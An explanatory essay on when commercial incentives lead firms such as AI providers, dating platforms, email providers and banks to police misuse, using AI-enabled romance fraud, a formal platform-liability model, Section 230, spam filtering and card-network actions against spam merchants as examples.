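# When commercial incentives alone suppress harmful AI deployments and when they fail

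## What self-policing is and which firms could do it

Self-policing is a firm's detection, blocking and removal of misuse without legal compulsion. Companies that run online services spend money on this, often when no law requires it. Email providers filter spam, marketplaces delist counterfeits and dating sites delete fake profiles. Misuse means that a customer or user uses a product to harm other people, as when a robber drives off in a rental car. It doesn't include faults in the product, such as bad brakes, which have their own body of law.

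Firms fight some kinds of misuse hard and do little about others, and much of the difference depends on what the misuse costs and earns them. This matters more with AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks using tools, websites and accounts, because one person directing an agent can do work that used to require a staff.

### One fraud, five firms

Suppose a fraudster sets an AI agent to run hundreds of fake dating profiles. The agent writes the biographies, replies to each match in their own language, keeps up the affection for weeks and then asks for money. In a warning from the University of New South Wales (UNSW, 2026), a researcher said that the grooming stage of romance fraud used to need constant human effort, but that agentic AI could plan and maintain the false relationship on its own.

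An intermediary is a firm whose service the misuse passes through. This fraud has at least five, and each has its own stake.

| Firm | What it supplies | What it may earn from the fraud | What the fraud may cost it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI provider | The model that writes the messages | Subscription or usage fees | Investigators' time and bad press |
| App developer | Software that connects the model to dating accounts | Sales or rental of the software | Its access to the model, if the provider bans it |
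| Cloud host | Servers on which the agent runs | Rent | Very little, unless complaints pile up |
| Dating platform | Profiles and introductions | Membership or message fees, and more profiles to show | Real users who lose trust and leave |
| Payment company | The transfer of the money | A fee on each transfer | Refunds and disputes, where it has to bear them |

The third column shows abuse revenue, which is what an intermediary earns from the misuse or from the people who commit it. Lost legitimate revenue is the money a firm loses from its other customers because the misuse continues, such as when users leave the dating platform.

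Real cases show how different firms control different links. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) describes a network that very likely worked from Cambodia, probably in or around Poipet, and ran romance, investment and gambling frauds. The network used ChatGPT to build personas, forge documents and translate messages to targets on WhatsApp and Telegram, then told victims to pay deposits or activation fees. After a lead from WhatsApp, OpenAI investigated, banned the accounts and shared its findings with other companies and the authorities. The ban stopped those accounts from using ChatGPT to write and translate, but other firms controlled the messaging and bank accounts and had to act for themselves. The network also advertised for human "chatters", so the operation was still some way short of an AI agent working alone.

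The app developer in such a chain may be an honest business whose product a fraudster has rented, or it may be taking part in the fraud. Anthropic (2025), the developer of the model Claude, investigated a romance scam bot among other cases of misuse. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic says its chatbot Claude used in extortion, fraud schemes* describes a bot of this kind on Telegram as one of several fraud schemes that criminals built for sale online. We should not expect a developer who builds such a bot to police its use.

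Sometimes the dating platform is itself fraudulent. Reuters' *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) reports that a cluster of ChatGPT accounts promoted a fake dating service to Indonesian men and, by OpenAI's estimate, likely defrauded hundreds of them a month. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions a network of fake dating apps. A legitimate platform would have the best commercial reason to protect daters, but in these cases there isn't one, so policing is left to the AI provider and the firms that carry the advertisements and payments.

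Neither "Will the industry police romance fraud?" nor "Will this firm police misuse?" has a single answer, because the incentive to self-police depends on both the firm and the misuse. *The economics of platform liability* (Lefouili and Madio, 2022) discusses an online marketplace whose incentive to screen sellers depends on the kind of counterfeit they sell. If the fakes are unsafe or plainly not what the buyer expected, and the marketplace wants buyers to come back, it has a reason to screen sellers. If the fakes are harmless imitations of branded shoes, which some buyers want because they are cheap, only the brand owner is hurt, and the marketplace may do better by leaving them up.

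### Who gets hurt, and who can pay

A noisy bar illustrates most of the terms in this section. Its customers are participants, because they can go elsewhere if the bar becomes unpleasant, and the owner then loses their money. The people who live upstairs are bystanders. They buy nothing from the bar, so they can't take their business elsewhere. Their lost sleep is an externality, a harm that falls on someone other than the party that causes it. A drunk who breaks a neighbour's window is judgment-proof if no court can make him pay, whether because he can't be identified, has fled abroad or has no money.

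In the dating fraud, the subscriber who falls for a fake profile is a participant from the dating platform's point of view. The person whose stolen photographs appear in the profile is a bystander, even if they have an account on the site, because closing it would not take the photographs down. The labels also depend on the firm. The defrauded subscriber may never have used the AI provider's product or heard of the cloud host. To those two firms the subscriber is a bystander, and they lose no money directly from the subscriber's anger.

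Spier and Van Loo (2025), in *Foundations for Platform Liability*, put this distinction at the centre of their economic case for making platforms pay for harm. A platform that depends on its users' participation has some reason to keep them safe, but much less reason to protect people who don't use it. Even the incentive to protect users can be weak, because users often cannot see how risky a platform is, and some use it compulsively even when it harms them. Lefouili and Madio add that a user whose friends are all on one network cannot easily move to another, so the platform has little reason to worry that the user will leave.

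The ordinary legal remedy is to go after the wrongdoer, who can prevent the harm more easily than anyone by not causing it. Online this often fails. Spier and Van Loo cite a prosecution over Russian interference in the 2016 US election, in which the government dropped its charges against the Russian companies because they had "no exposure to meaningful punishment". A fraudster in a Cambodian compound is similarly hard to punish. When the wrongdoer is judgment-proof, the intermediaries are often the only parties who can both stop the harm and be penalized financially for failing to.

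### What it means for incentives to act alone

Commercial incentives act alone when a firm faces no liability for the misuse, no regulation that requires it to act, and no credible threat of either. Few firms are in that position. A platform may delete accounts because its users are leaving or because it hopes to head off a new law, and an observer can't tell which from the deletions. Lefouili and Madio list expected regulatory change among a platform's ordinary motives, alongside its reputation and the quality of its network. In practice, commercial incentives act alone only to a degree, which depends on how much of the policing would continue if the legal threat went away.

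The United States has come closer to the pure case than most places because of Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Section 230 grew out of two defamation suits, which Spier and Van Loo retell. In 1991 a federal court in New York found that CompuServe, an early online service, was not liable for a subscriber's post, partly because it exercised no editorial control and so was like a library. In 1995 a New York state court held a rival, Prodigy, liable for an anonymous post because it moderated its boards and so was like a newspaper. Services that moderated posts therefore faced more legal risk than those that didn't.

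Congress removed that risk with two provisions in the U.S. Code section *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*. Under the first, no online service counts as "the publisher or speaker" of information that someone else provides. The second protects a service that removes objectionable material in good faith. Neither provision requires a service to remove anything.

That choice reflected a belief about markets. One stated aim of the statute is to preserve a "vibrant and competitive free market" for the internet, and Spier and Van Loo find that platform immunity generally rests on two assumptions, that liability would stifle a young industry and that platforms already had enough commercial reason to deal with bad actors. They found no economic research behind either assumption when Congress acted. In 2010 the legal economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell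 gave a more rigorous version of the second. They argued that buyers pay more for safe products and avoid dangerous ones, so manufacturers of widely sold goods have good reason to make them safe even without product liability. Amazon has quoted their article in court. Spier and Van Loo reply that the argument depends on informed customers, a working safety regulator and victims who are themselves customers, and that online platforms often lack all three. Spier and Van Loo are arguing for more liability, but their point about victims who are not customers is textbook economics, and Lefouili and Madio make it too.

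The best-known defence of Section 230 today rests on a different argument, about what liability would do to platforms and their users. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, points out that users uploaded 500 hours of video a minute to YouTube in 2022, far too much for people to review before publication (EFF 2023). Automated filters take down lawful work by journalists and artists, and many small platforms could not afford even those. This argument could be entirely right and platforms could still do too little about misuse that does not hurt them.

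The shield does not cover federal criminal law or intellectual property law, and since 2018 it has not blocked certain claims and prosecutions over sex trafficking. A separate 1998 law protects a platform from copyright liability only if it doesn't know about the infringement and removes the material quickly once notified. Spier and Van Loo report that YouTube took more than 1.5 billion copyright actions in 2022, over 99 percent of them automated. They compare this with defamation, where victims of false posts and fake reviews can do little. The contrast suggests that law matters a great deal, but film studios and record labels are also YouTube's business partners, so it would have some reason to please them anyway.

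In the dating fraud, Section 230 protects the dating platform more clearly than the AI provider. In *Carafano v. Metrosplash.com* (2003), a federal appeals court held that the law protected a dating site on which someone had posted a fake profile of a famous actress. The profile had brought strangers to her home and lewd messages to her answering machine. The AI provider's position is less clear from the statute's text. The statute covers information from "another" source, and it defines a source as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A provider whose model composes a love letter arguably fits that description. Yet the statute also lists tools that "translate content" among the services it covers, and translation was a large part of what the Cambodian network wanted. A provider that cannot be sure of its immunity is already policing under some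 threat of legal liability.

### Suppressed, tolerated or encouraged

Commercial incentives can lead to three results. In the best one, the firm suppresses the misuse because nearly everyone who pays it wants the misuse gone. Lefouili and Madio give the example of a video site for families, whose viewers are sensitive and whose advertisers do not want their brands next to anything nasty.

More often, a firm probably removes misuse until further effort would cost more than it brings in, and tolerates the rest. That stopping point shifts when the firm's costs or owners change. Twitter, for example, cut back its moderation heavily after Elon Musk bought it in 2022. A large number of removals does not show that a firm has gone beyond this point. Facebook disables over a billion accounts a year, according to Spier and Van Loo, but that figure is hard to interpret without the prevalence of fake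 accounts, meaning the share of activity that is still misuse after the removals.

Other firms gain from the misuse and have reason to encourage it. Lefouili and Madio describe a model in which a marketplace deliberately admits low-quality sellers because buyers then have to search longer and sellers compete less fiercely. This is profitable as long as the gain exceeds what the marketplace loses from buyers who now expect worse goods. Women who used AmoLatina.com and related dating sites told the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ, 2026) that they had paid for every text, emoji and video message to people with attractive profiles, who used the site for free and offered no prospect of romance. If a platform arranges such profiles itself, it is the wrongdoer, and the problem is no longer one of self-policing.

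### The questions to ask

Someone who wants to predict which result a given firm will produce can take eight questions in order.

1. Does removal pay? The dating platform has to set the cost of finding fake profiles, including the honest users it blocks by mistake (false positives), against the revenue it protects.
2. Who bears the cost of the misuse? A firm that pays for the damage out of its own pocket needs little urging.
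3. Who is the paying customer? On a site that charges by the message, the victim pays the platform. On a site that sells advertising, the fraudster may.
4. Does the abuse raise the numbers the firm reports? A fake profile counts as a member until somebody deletes it.
5. Are the victims outsiders? If so, they have no custom to withdraw, and any pressure has to come through the press, advertisers or employees.
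6. Can the firm see the misuse? The AI provider may see drafts of affectionate messages, which look much like anyone else's. The payment company sees transfers and no messages.
7. Can the misuser move? Displacement is the shift of misusers from a firm that blocks them to one that does not, and for AI it includes the shift to open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters so that anyone can run them on their own machines. Anthropic banned a customer who had used Claude to build a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service. The system itself ran on local models, so the ban ended the engineering help and left the system running.
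8. Was the law doing the work? This one tests the evidence. If a dating site deleted its fake profiles while a regulator was threatening to fine it, its record is a poor guide to what an unthreatened site would do.

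## Calculating whether removing a misuser pays

A marketplace that removes a counterfeiter loses the commission on the counterfeiter's future sales, on top of the money it spent on the search. It gains if honest customers would otherwise have left, or if a court would otherwise have made it pay damages. Removal is profitable only when these gains exceed the lost commission and the cost of the search.

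Hua and Spier (2025) formally model this calculation in *Holding Platforms Liable*. Kathryn Spier also wrote *Foundations for Platform Liability* with Rory Van Loo, so the two works are not independent.

### A platform whose users never leave

The platform in the model connects users, who join for free, with firms, such as sellers or advertisers, that pay a fee each time they deal with a user. Some of the firms are harmful, and the platform has to spend money to find out which ones. The numbers below are invented for illustration and describe a marketplace with 10,000 sellers who each make one sale.

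| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| λ | Share of sellers who are harmful | 0.05 |
| e | Share of harmful sellers the platform detects and blocks | The platform chooses it |
| p | Fee the platform earns on each sale | $10 |
| αb, αg | What a harmful or a safe seller makes on a sale before the fee | $30, $10 |
| θb, θg | Probability that a sale by a harmful or a safe seller causes harm | 0.8, 0.05 |
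| d | Size of the harm when it happens | $100 |
| ws, wp | Damages that the seller and the platform pay when harm happens | $0, $0 |
| c(e) | Cost of detection, per seller on the platform | 1.5e² |

The platform's profit per seller is

(1 − e)λ(p − θb·wp) + (1 − λ)(p − θg·wp) − c(e).

The first part is what the platform earns from the harmful sellers it fails to catch, minus the damages it expects to pay for them. The second part is the same calculation for safe sellers, and the third is the cost of looking for harmful sellers.

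If wp is zero, the platform owes nothing for harm and its profit is (1 − e)λp + (1 − λ)p − c(e). Raising e shrinks the first term, leaves the second unchanged and increases the cost, so the platform does best with e = 0, which means not looking for harmful sellers at all. Hua and Spier find that this changes once θb·wp, the damages the platform expects to pay on a harmful sale, exceeds the fee p, because each harmful seller then loses the platform money.

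The zero depends on this version of the model's assumption that all users get more from the platform than they expect to lose to harmful firms, so nobody leaves. That is extreme for a shop, but it is close to the position of someone whose friends are all on one social network, and it also describes bystanders.

The calculation comes out differently for society as a whole. A harmful sale does $80 of expected harm and earns the seller $30, so preventing it is worth $50. The cost of finding one more of the 500 harmful sellers rises steadily, from almost nothing for the first to $60 for the last. It reaches $50 when the platform has caught 83 percent of them, and catching more would cost society more than it saves. Hua and Spier count the harmful seller's profit as a benefit to society, which is reasonable for someone who sells shoddy phone chargers but strange for a thief. If we leave out the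 $30, preventing each sale is worth $80, which is more than the cost of finding even the last seller, so it would be best for society to remove all 500.

### Adding the customers who leave

Harmful interactions sometimes drive away legitimate customers. Let L be the revenue from these customers that the platform loses per harmful interaction. Hua and Spier's baseline model doesn't include this loss, and adding it changes the first part of the profit to (1 − e)λ(p − L − θb·wp).

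With no liability, blocking a harmful seller now gains the platform L and costs it p, plus the cost of the search. If L is smaller than p, the platform does best to leave every harmful seller alone.

Suppose L is $25. The marketplace then gains $15 from each harmful seller it blocks, so it keeps looking until the next one would cost $15 to find. It stops after blocking 125 sellers, or 25 percent of the harmful ones, which leaves it about $940 better off than if it had blocked none. Blocking the 83 percent that society wants would leave it about $4,200 worse off than blocking none.

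| Situation | Gain from blocking one more misuser, before search costs | Share of misusers detected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Society's own calculation | $50 | 83% |
| Customers react, L = $25 | $15 | 25% |
| Victims are bystanders, L = $0 | −$10 | 0% |
| L = $25, and the platform owes $20 per harmful sale | $35 | 58% |
| L = $25, and each removal also costs one honest seller | $5 | 8% |
| L = $25, and misusers pay double the fee | $5 | 8% |
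| L = $25, and detection costs a third as much | $15 | 75% |

The harmless fake branded shoes in Lefouili and Madio's example belong in the bystander row.

Cheaper detection leads to more policing only if a platform already has a reason to look. If better software cut the cost of the search by two-thirds, the marketplace with L = $25 would catch 75 percent of harmful sellers instead of 25 percent, but the one whose victims are bystanders would still catch none. Spier and Van Loo point to automated screening as a reason to expect more of platforms than in the 1990s. On this arithmetic, the software makes policing easier without giving platforms a reason to do it, which is roughly why they go on to argue for liability.

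The platform also puts less effort into detecting rare misuse, because it has to screen everybody to find it. If 1 percent of sellers were harmful instead of 5 percent, the marketplace would catch only 5 percent of the harmful ones. The threshold doesn't change, since neither the share of misusers nor the cost of detection affects whether L exceeds p.

This calculation assumes L is the same for every harmful sale, which is probably wrong. A buyer may put one fake down to bad luck but stop using the site after three. If most buyers behave like this, a platform will remove misusers only until the misuse is rare enough to go unnoticed.

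### Honest customers blocked by mistake

Each false positive loses the platform a paying customer. In the example, losing one honest seller for every misuser removed is enough to bring detection down from 25 percent to 8 percent. A filter can make that many mistakes without being a bad one, because the marketplace has 19 honest sellers for every harmful one. A filter that is 19 times more likely to block a harmful seller than an honest one will therefore block equal numbers of each. When it catches 8 percent of the harmful sellers, it blocks less than half a percent of the honest ones.

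Mistakes justify some restraint, so society's preferred level of detection also falls, from 83 to 75 percent. It falls by less than the platform's because the platform loses its whole $10 fee on each honest seller it blocks, while society loses only $5, which is the seller's $10 minus the $5 of harm that even a safe seller does on average. Hua and Spier conclude in their appendix that liability should be at least as high with false positives as without them, and often higher.

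That conclusion assumes the platform charges so much that an honest seller makes nothing after the fee, and so loses nothing if blocked by mistake. Real sellers can lose their livelihoods. The platform has little reason to count those losses, and a rule that pushed it to block more people would increase them. I don't think the model shows how much weight these losses should get.

### Charging misusers more

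A platform might charge suspicious customers more instead of removing them, as Meta has done with advertisers it suspected of fraud. This makes misusers more valuable to the platform, even though it looks like a penalty. If harmful sellers pay $20 instead of $10, the marketplace gains only $5 by blocking one, so it catches 8 percent of them instead of 25 percent. Hua and Spier rule out such surcharges in their main model and explain why in a footnote. If a platform could charge detected misusers extra, it would take more liability to make the platform remove them.

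The footnote concerns misusers the platform has already found, and for them the effect is stronger than it appears in the table. A counterfeiter who makes $30 on a sale will pay a fee of up to $30. If the marketplace charges $28 and loses $25 from its other customers, it still makes $3 more by keeping the counterfeiter than by blocking them. A fee above $30 would drive the counterfeiter away, as a ban would.

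Raising the fee for everyone drives out misusers only if they are the first to go. With the numbers above they are the last. Honest sellers leave once the fee passes $10, and harmful ones stay until it reaches $30. The order reverses if harmful sellers expect to pay enough in damages themselves. Hua and Spier put the turning point at

ŵ = (αb − αg) / (θb − θg),

which comes to about $27 here. Suppose courts made sellers pay $30 each time they caused $100 of harm. A harmful sale would then be worth $6 to the seller and an honest one $8.50. A fee of $8.50 would keep every honest seller and drive out every harmful one, without any searching. The marketplace would choose that fee, because 9,500 sellers at $8.50 bring in more than 10,000 at $6. Just above the turning point, where both kinds of seller would pay nearly the same, it may prefer a slightly lower fee that keeps them all.

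A fraudster working abroad under a false name expects to pay no damages, so a general price rise will usually fail to remove the people who are hardest to punish. It can work against misuse that earns very little per interaction. Hua and Spier assume that harm is more profitable than honest trade, but where it is less profitable, a small charge removes the misuser even if no court can punish them.

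A nonrefundable entry fee is more promising. Suppose sellers pay $10 to join and no commission afterwards. A counterfeiter then pays $10 for a chance at $30, and would lose money on average if the platform catches more than two-thirds of counterfeiters, so none would apply. But the platform has to be ready to catch that many, and Hua and Spier find that a platform that faces no liability and whose users stay regardless would neither charge the fee nor do the detection.

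### How strongly customers react

When no court can reach the misuser or the platform, whether removing the misuser pays depends mostly on L. The second version of Hua and Spier's model, which covers retail platforms where users decide whether to buy, offers a way to think about the size of L. Buyers take into account some share δ of the harm and so pay less for goods, which limits the fee the platform can charge. With liability set to zero, their equations imply that each harmful sale costs the platform δ × θb × d in lower fees.

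A harmful sale in the marketplace does $80 of expected harm, so an L of $25 means that buyers react to slightly under a third of that harm. The platform starts policing when buyers react to more than an eighth of it. If they react to all of it, the platform wants to remove more harmful sellers than would be best for society, because it ignores the profit those sellers make.

This works only if buyers can see how hard the platform looks for counterfeiters. If they can't, the price they will pay depends on how safe they believe the marketplace is, and catching one more counterfeiter doesn't change that belief. The platform would lose a fee and gain nothing, so in this version it does no policing, even when buyers know the average risk exactly. Repeat business should soften the result, since people learn from bad purchases and leave reviews. Hua and Spier also mention reviews, but note that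 buyers fear retaliation for bad ratings and that sellers manipulate reviews or buy fake ones.

The best-known argument that customers react strongly enough is in Polinsky and Shavell's *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability* (2010). The paper is about product faults, not misuse, but its reasoning carries over. Consumers and regulators both notice problems in widely sold products, so liability can add only a little more safety. Liability is also expensive, because the two sides together spend more than a dollar on legal costs for every dollar a victim receives. Polinsky and Shavell report that liability had produced no measurable gain in safety for any of the several widely sold products that researchers had studied.

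That evidence is weaker than it seems. The studies covered private aircraft, cars and childhood vaccines, and Spier and Van Loo cite a review that called such work at best "suggestive", because regulation and other influences on accidents were changing at the same time. Regulators also watch all three industries closely, so even if liability added nothing there, we couldn't conclude that customers alone had kept the products safe.

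The hidden risks and compulsive use that Spier and Van Loo discuss are reasons for L to be small on platforms. A shopper can't know that a retractable dog leash might snap and blind them, and disclosure doesn't help much when reading every privacy policy one encounters would take 244 hours a year, according to one estimate they cite. They also cite a study that attributed about 30 percent of social media use to self-control problems.

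Their last reason would apply even to well-informed people with perfect self-control. A firm sets its quality to please the customers who are close to leaving, because only their money is at stake. If those customers care less about safety than the loyal ones do, the firm will provide too little safety. The economist Michael Spence made this point about product quality in the 1970s. Hua and Spier describe the opposite case, in which loyal users get so much out of dealing with firms that they mind the screening more than users close to leaving do, and the platform screens too much.

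Polinsky and Shavell seem to me to have the better of it where customers can see the harm and know whom to blame.

Spier and Van Loo have the stronger argument where the harm is hidden or arrives much later. Both sides agree that the case for liability is stronger when the harm falls on bystanders. Polinsky and Shavell give the examples of fishermen after an oil spill and homeowners near an exploding chemical factory. A platform that quotes their article to defend immunity for harm to strangers contradicts the article's conclusion.

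Advertisers can supply the missing pressure on a platform that is free to use. *Content moderation and advertising in social media platforms*, by Madio and Quinn, models a site that earns its money from advertisers who dislike appearing next to unsafe content. Unsafe here means not plainly illegal but potentially embarrassing to a brand, so it overlaps only partly with misuse. If users like this content, removing it pleases advertisers but shrinks the audience they pay to reach. The site then removes nothing unless the damage to an advertiser's reputation outweighs the revenue from the extra users the content attracts. This is the same kind of threshold as L > p, with the advertiser as the customer who might leave. Madio and Quinn cite Tumblr, a blogging site that banned pornography in late 2018 to keep advertisers comfortable and lost nearly 30 percent of its traffic.

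### Whether competition helps

Competition might raise L, because unhappy users can go elsewhere. Hua and Spier find that it can raise L enough to make liability unnecessary, but Madio and Quinn find that competition often leads platforms to moderate less.

The appendix to Hua and Spier models two platforms at opposite ends of a street, with users living along it. Firms can join both platforms, but each user joins only one, based on distance and safety. Distance represents all the other differences between the platforms. Suppose the $80 of expected harm falls on users, and one platform detects ten percentage points more of the harmful firms than its rival. The safer platform gets 70 percent of the users if a user at one end would lose only $1 of value by using the platform at the other end, but 52 percent if that user would lose $10.

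Competition between platforms that are close substitutes is therefore a strong incentive to keep harmful firms out. If harmful firms are the first to leave when prices rise, both platforms price them out and liability is unnecessary. If safe firms would leave first, the platforms compete on detection instead and spend too much on it, until their profits are gone. As the platforms become less alike, each behaves more like a monopolist, and without liability, detection falls back towards zero.

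Madio and Quinn also model two platforms that compete for users, but theirs show ads, which users find annoying. A platform that moderates more attracts more advertisers, and the additional ads push users towards the rival. The platform loses more users this way when switching is easy. Tougher competition therefore lowers moderation, unless users dislike the unsafe content strongly enough to outweigh the additional ads. In their equations, the dislike has to exceed half the product of the annoyance of an ad and the damage that unsafe content does to an advertiser.

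The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the models make different assumptions about users. Users in Hua and Spier's model suffer from the harmful firms, can see what each platform does about them, and don't mind being shown more safe firms. These assumptions make competition more likely to curb harm. Madio and Quinn allow for users who enjoy the content, or who dislike it less than they dislike advertising. Neither paper tests its prediction about competition on real platforms.

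It matters whether a particular misuse would make people switch platforms. Daters who keep meeting fake profiles might well move to a site with fewer, if they could tell which site that was. People who enjoy an outrageous fabricated video won't leave the site that hosts it, and a rival that removes such videos may lose viewers. In Hua and Spier's setup, competition for users does nothing when all the victims are bystanders, because no user has a reason to prefer the platform that protects bystanders.

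### What an outsider can estimate

The fee p is usually the easiest number to find. Marketplaces publish their commissions, AI providers publish their prices, and advertisers know what they pay. The fee is harder to work out when the misuser pays nothing directly. Spier and Van Loo point out that bad actors who use a site for free still add to the audience it sells, and that their posts can keep other people on the site for longer. An estimate based on fees alone will therefore understate what the site earns from them.

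A researcher can roughly estimate liability per harmful interaction from statutes, court decisions and refund rules. Estimating the share of misusers takes more work, but the researcher can order a sample of goods or reply to a sample of profiles and count the bad ones. Removal totals can't replace this sampling. To estimate e, the researcher would have to set up harmless test accounts that behave like misusers and count how many are not removed.

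Costs are harder to estimate. A firm may disclose how many moderators it employs, which gives some idea of its total spending but little idea of the cost of catching one more misuser. That cost probably rises as the firm catches more of them. Madio and Quinn quote Ofcom, the British communications regulator, as saying that hiring more moderators may bring diminishing returns once automatic systems have moved the worst material to the front of the queue. They also cite Facebook's statement that its costs vary between countries with language and culture, so a firm that polices a misuse well in English may do much less about it in another language. To estimate false positives, an outsider can look at how often appeals succeed, though many people who lose an account never appeal.

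L is the hardest input to observe. Advertisers sometimes announce that they are leaving, but ordinary users stop logging in without saying why, and only the firm can check whether those who met a scam leave more often than those who didn't. But a forecaster often needs to know only whether L is larger than p. It probably is when the victims are the firm's best customers and the misusers pay it almost nothing. If the victims are strangers to the firm, L is close to zero unless advertisers, staff or the press object.

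The firm's spending can narrow the range further. If it pays $5 to find each additional misuser and expects no legal trouble, it presumably believes that L exceeds p by at least $5. This inference fails if the firm is spending the money to satisfy a regulator.

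## Who bears the cost: email spam and robocalls

Email providers filter spam heavily, although no American law requires it. American phone companies did much less about robocalls (automated calls that play a recorded or artificial voice) until Congress acted at the end of 2019, and many still do little. Both are nearly free to send, annoy almost everyone who receives them and often come from people no court can reach. But robocallers pay at least one of the phone companies that carry their calls, while spammers pay nothing to the firm that delivers their email.

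### Why email providers filter

When a spammer writes to a Gmail address, Google has to receive, scan and perhaps store the message, and earns nothing for doing so. An email provider gives up no fee when it blocks a spammer, unlike the marketplace in the last section, which lost a $10 fee for each misuser it blocked. Some filtering therefore saves the provider money as soon as delivering spam costs it more than catching it.

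Part of that cost is equipment. In a passage that New Statesman quotes, the economists Justin Rao and David Reiley estimate that email needs more than five times the server capacity it would need without spam. The rest is revenue lost when users leave. Someone whose inbox fills with junk may open an account elsewhere, and the provider then loses their subscription or the advertising revenue. Many people will put up with some spam before they leave, because every friend and bank has their old address. Even so, a weak threat of leaving can justify filtering when the provider earns no fee for delivering spam.

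Companies that send bulk mail for shops and newsletters get their money from senders, but they still have a reason to turn spammers away, because email providers judge them by the mail they send. If one customer sends spam, the other customers' newsletters may end up in the spam folder too.

### How filtering works

An email provider first looks at where a message came from. It keeps a record of each sending server and domain, including how often users have reported its earlier messages as spam. It combines this record with clues from the text, links and attachments to decide whether to deliver the message, put it in the spam folder or reject it.

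Providers also check that senders are who they claim to be, so that spammers can't exploit someone else's good reputation. Under the SPF standard, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers allowed to send its mail. Under DKIM, the sending server adds a cryptographic signature. DMARC ties these checks to the address the reader sees and lets the domain's owner tell receivers what to do with mail that fails. A spammer can pass all three checks by registering a new domain, but that domain starts without a good reputation.

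Spam filtering favours large providers. A filter costs about as much to write for a thousand inboxes as for a billion, and a provider with a billion sees each new spam campaign sooner. Reiley and Rao argue in *The Economics of Spam* (2012) that these economies of scale helped to concentrate email among a few companies.

Email providers as large as Google can set terms for everyone else. Kumaran (2023), in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox*, announced that from February 2024 Google would require anyone who sends over 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses to authenticate their mail, let people unsubscribe with one click and keep spam reports under a limit. Yahoo, a competitor, backed the same changes. Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* sets the limit at 0.3 percent of messages and advises senders to stay below 0.1 percent. Senders who exceed the 0.3 percent limit get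 no help with delivery problems until their rate has stayed below it for seven days in a row. Google tightened enforcement in November 2025 and now rejects some mail that breaks the rules.

It is unclear how much spam these rules have prevented. Kumaran reported that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users had fallen by 75 percent, but that drop followed an earlier, looser requirement that Google introduced in 2022. Spammers can also send authenticated mail if they configure their domains properly, so the figure doesn't measure how much spam fell.

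Language models let a spammer write fluently in any language and make every copy different, which weakens filters that look for repeated wording or bad grammar. They help much less against filters that use the sender's record or reports from recipients. An AI agent could register domains and build a good record for each, but every reported message would still count against the domain that sent it. Outsiders can't easily tell whether the filters have remained effective. Google's claim that Gmail stops more than 99.9 percent of spam, phishing and malware dates from October 2023 and gives one figure for all unwanted mail. Email providers' incentive to block spam hasn't changed, since AI-written spam earns them no more than any other kind.

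### What spam costs and what it earns

Reiley and Rao estimated that spam costs about $20 billion a year and brings in about $200 million for spammers and the merchants they advertise, a ratio of 100 to 1. By their estimate, spam is three times as wasteful as car theft.

The paper's revenue estimate relies on computer scientists who had studied spammers' operations from the inside. Its cost estimate adds spending on technology to the time people lose to spam that gets past the filters. Digitopoly's *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), a post by an economist who had discussed the paper at a conference, describes the time cost as the number of such messages multiplied by the cost of dealing with each. Small changes in the assumptions change this figure a lot. If deleting a message takes five seconds and an hour is worth $25, each message costs about 3.5 cents. If it takes two seconds,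 the time cost falls by 60 percent.

The other figures are also imprecise. Digitopoly gives the spammers' benefit as around $300 million, which would lower the ratio to 67 to 1. The New Statesman passage describes the $20 billion as a worldwide cost, but the published paper's abstract describes it as a cost to American firms and consumers. In one version the ratio compares cost with spammers' profit, and in another with their revenue, which must be larger. These discrepancies don't change the main conclusion. If the true cost were a tenth of the estimate, spam would still do ten times as much harm as it earns. That alone wouldn't make anyone police it, since most of the wasted time is users' rather than providers'.

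### What the CAN-SPAM Act added

Congress passed the CAN-SPAM Act in December 2003, and it took effect the following month. It lets companies email strangers without permission if they identify themselves honestly and offer a way to opt out. They must honour opt-out requests within ten business days. Federal agencies, state attorneys general and internet providers can sue violators, but ordinary recipients can't. The Act does not require providers to filter email, and it lets them refuse even mail that complies with it.

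Nearly a decade later, spam still made up most email traffic, with a share of 80 to 90 percent over the preceding few years that showed signs of falling only in 2012, according to Conversable Economist's *Email Spam Declines?* (2013). The share might have been higher without the law, but a ban on false sender details does little to stop anonymous senders abroad.

The CAN-SPAM Act probably did more to improve lawful marketing than to stop illegal spam, since a known company has a reputation and assets to lose. Google is now stricter than the law even with lawful marketers, giving bulk senders two days to process an opt-out instead of ten business days. The penalty for ignoring this rule is poor delivery to Gmail users, which most marketers have more reason to fear than a lawsuit.

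### The banks that served spammers

Spam that sells goods is vulnerable at the payment stage, which filters don't affect. A customer who buys counterfeit pills by card sends money through Visa or Mastercard to the seller's bank. *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011), from the security publication Virus Bulletin, describes research that traced 95 percent of product spam to banks in Azerbaijan, Latvia and St. Kitts and Nevis.

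Those banks had the opposite incentive to an email provider's. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) explain that an ordinary shop might pay under 2 percent of each sale to have its card payments processed, while a high-risk seller might pay 10 percent or more. The bank's main cost in dealing with high-risk sellers is its liability when customers dispute their payments and the seller has vanished. To cover that risk, banks commonly held back 10 percent of a high-risk seller's revenue for three to six months.

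Owners of counterfeited brands paid for much of the investigation because they were losing sales. They made test purchases, identified the sites and complained to the card networks, which traced these accounts and told the banks to close them or face fines. From June 2011 Visa also raised its fines and demanded more checks on high-risk sellers. This pressure was commercial, but the government helped organize it, and a White House official responsible for intellectual property took part in the talks that set it up.

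McCoy and colleagues followed 40 sales networks for two years and compared 48 merchant accounts that drew complaints with 185 that didn't. In all but a few cases, an account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The researchers then checked what happened when they next bought from the same network.

| After the account went out of use | No complaint (185) | Complaint (48) |
| --- | --- | --- |
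| Payment went through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Payment went through a different bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further purchase succeeded | 18% | 21% |

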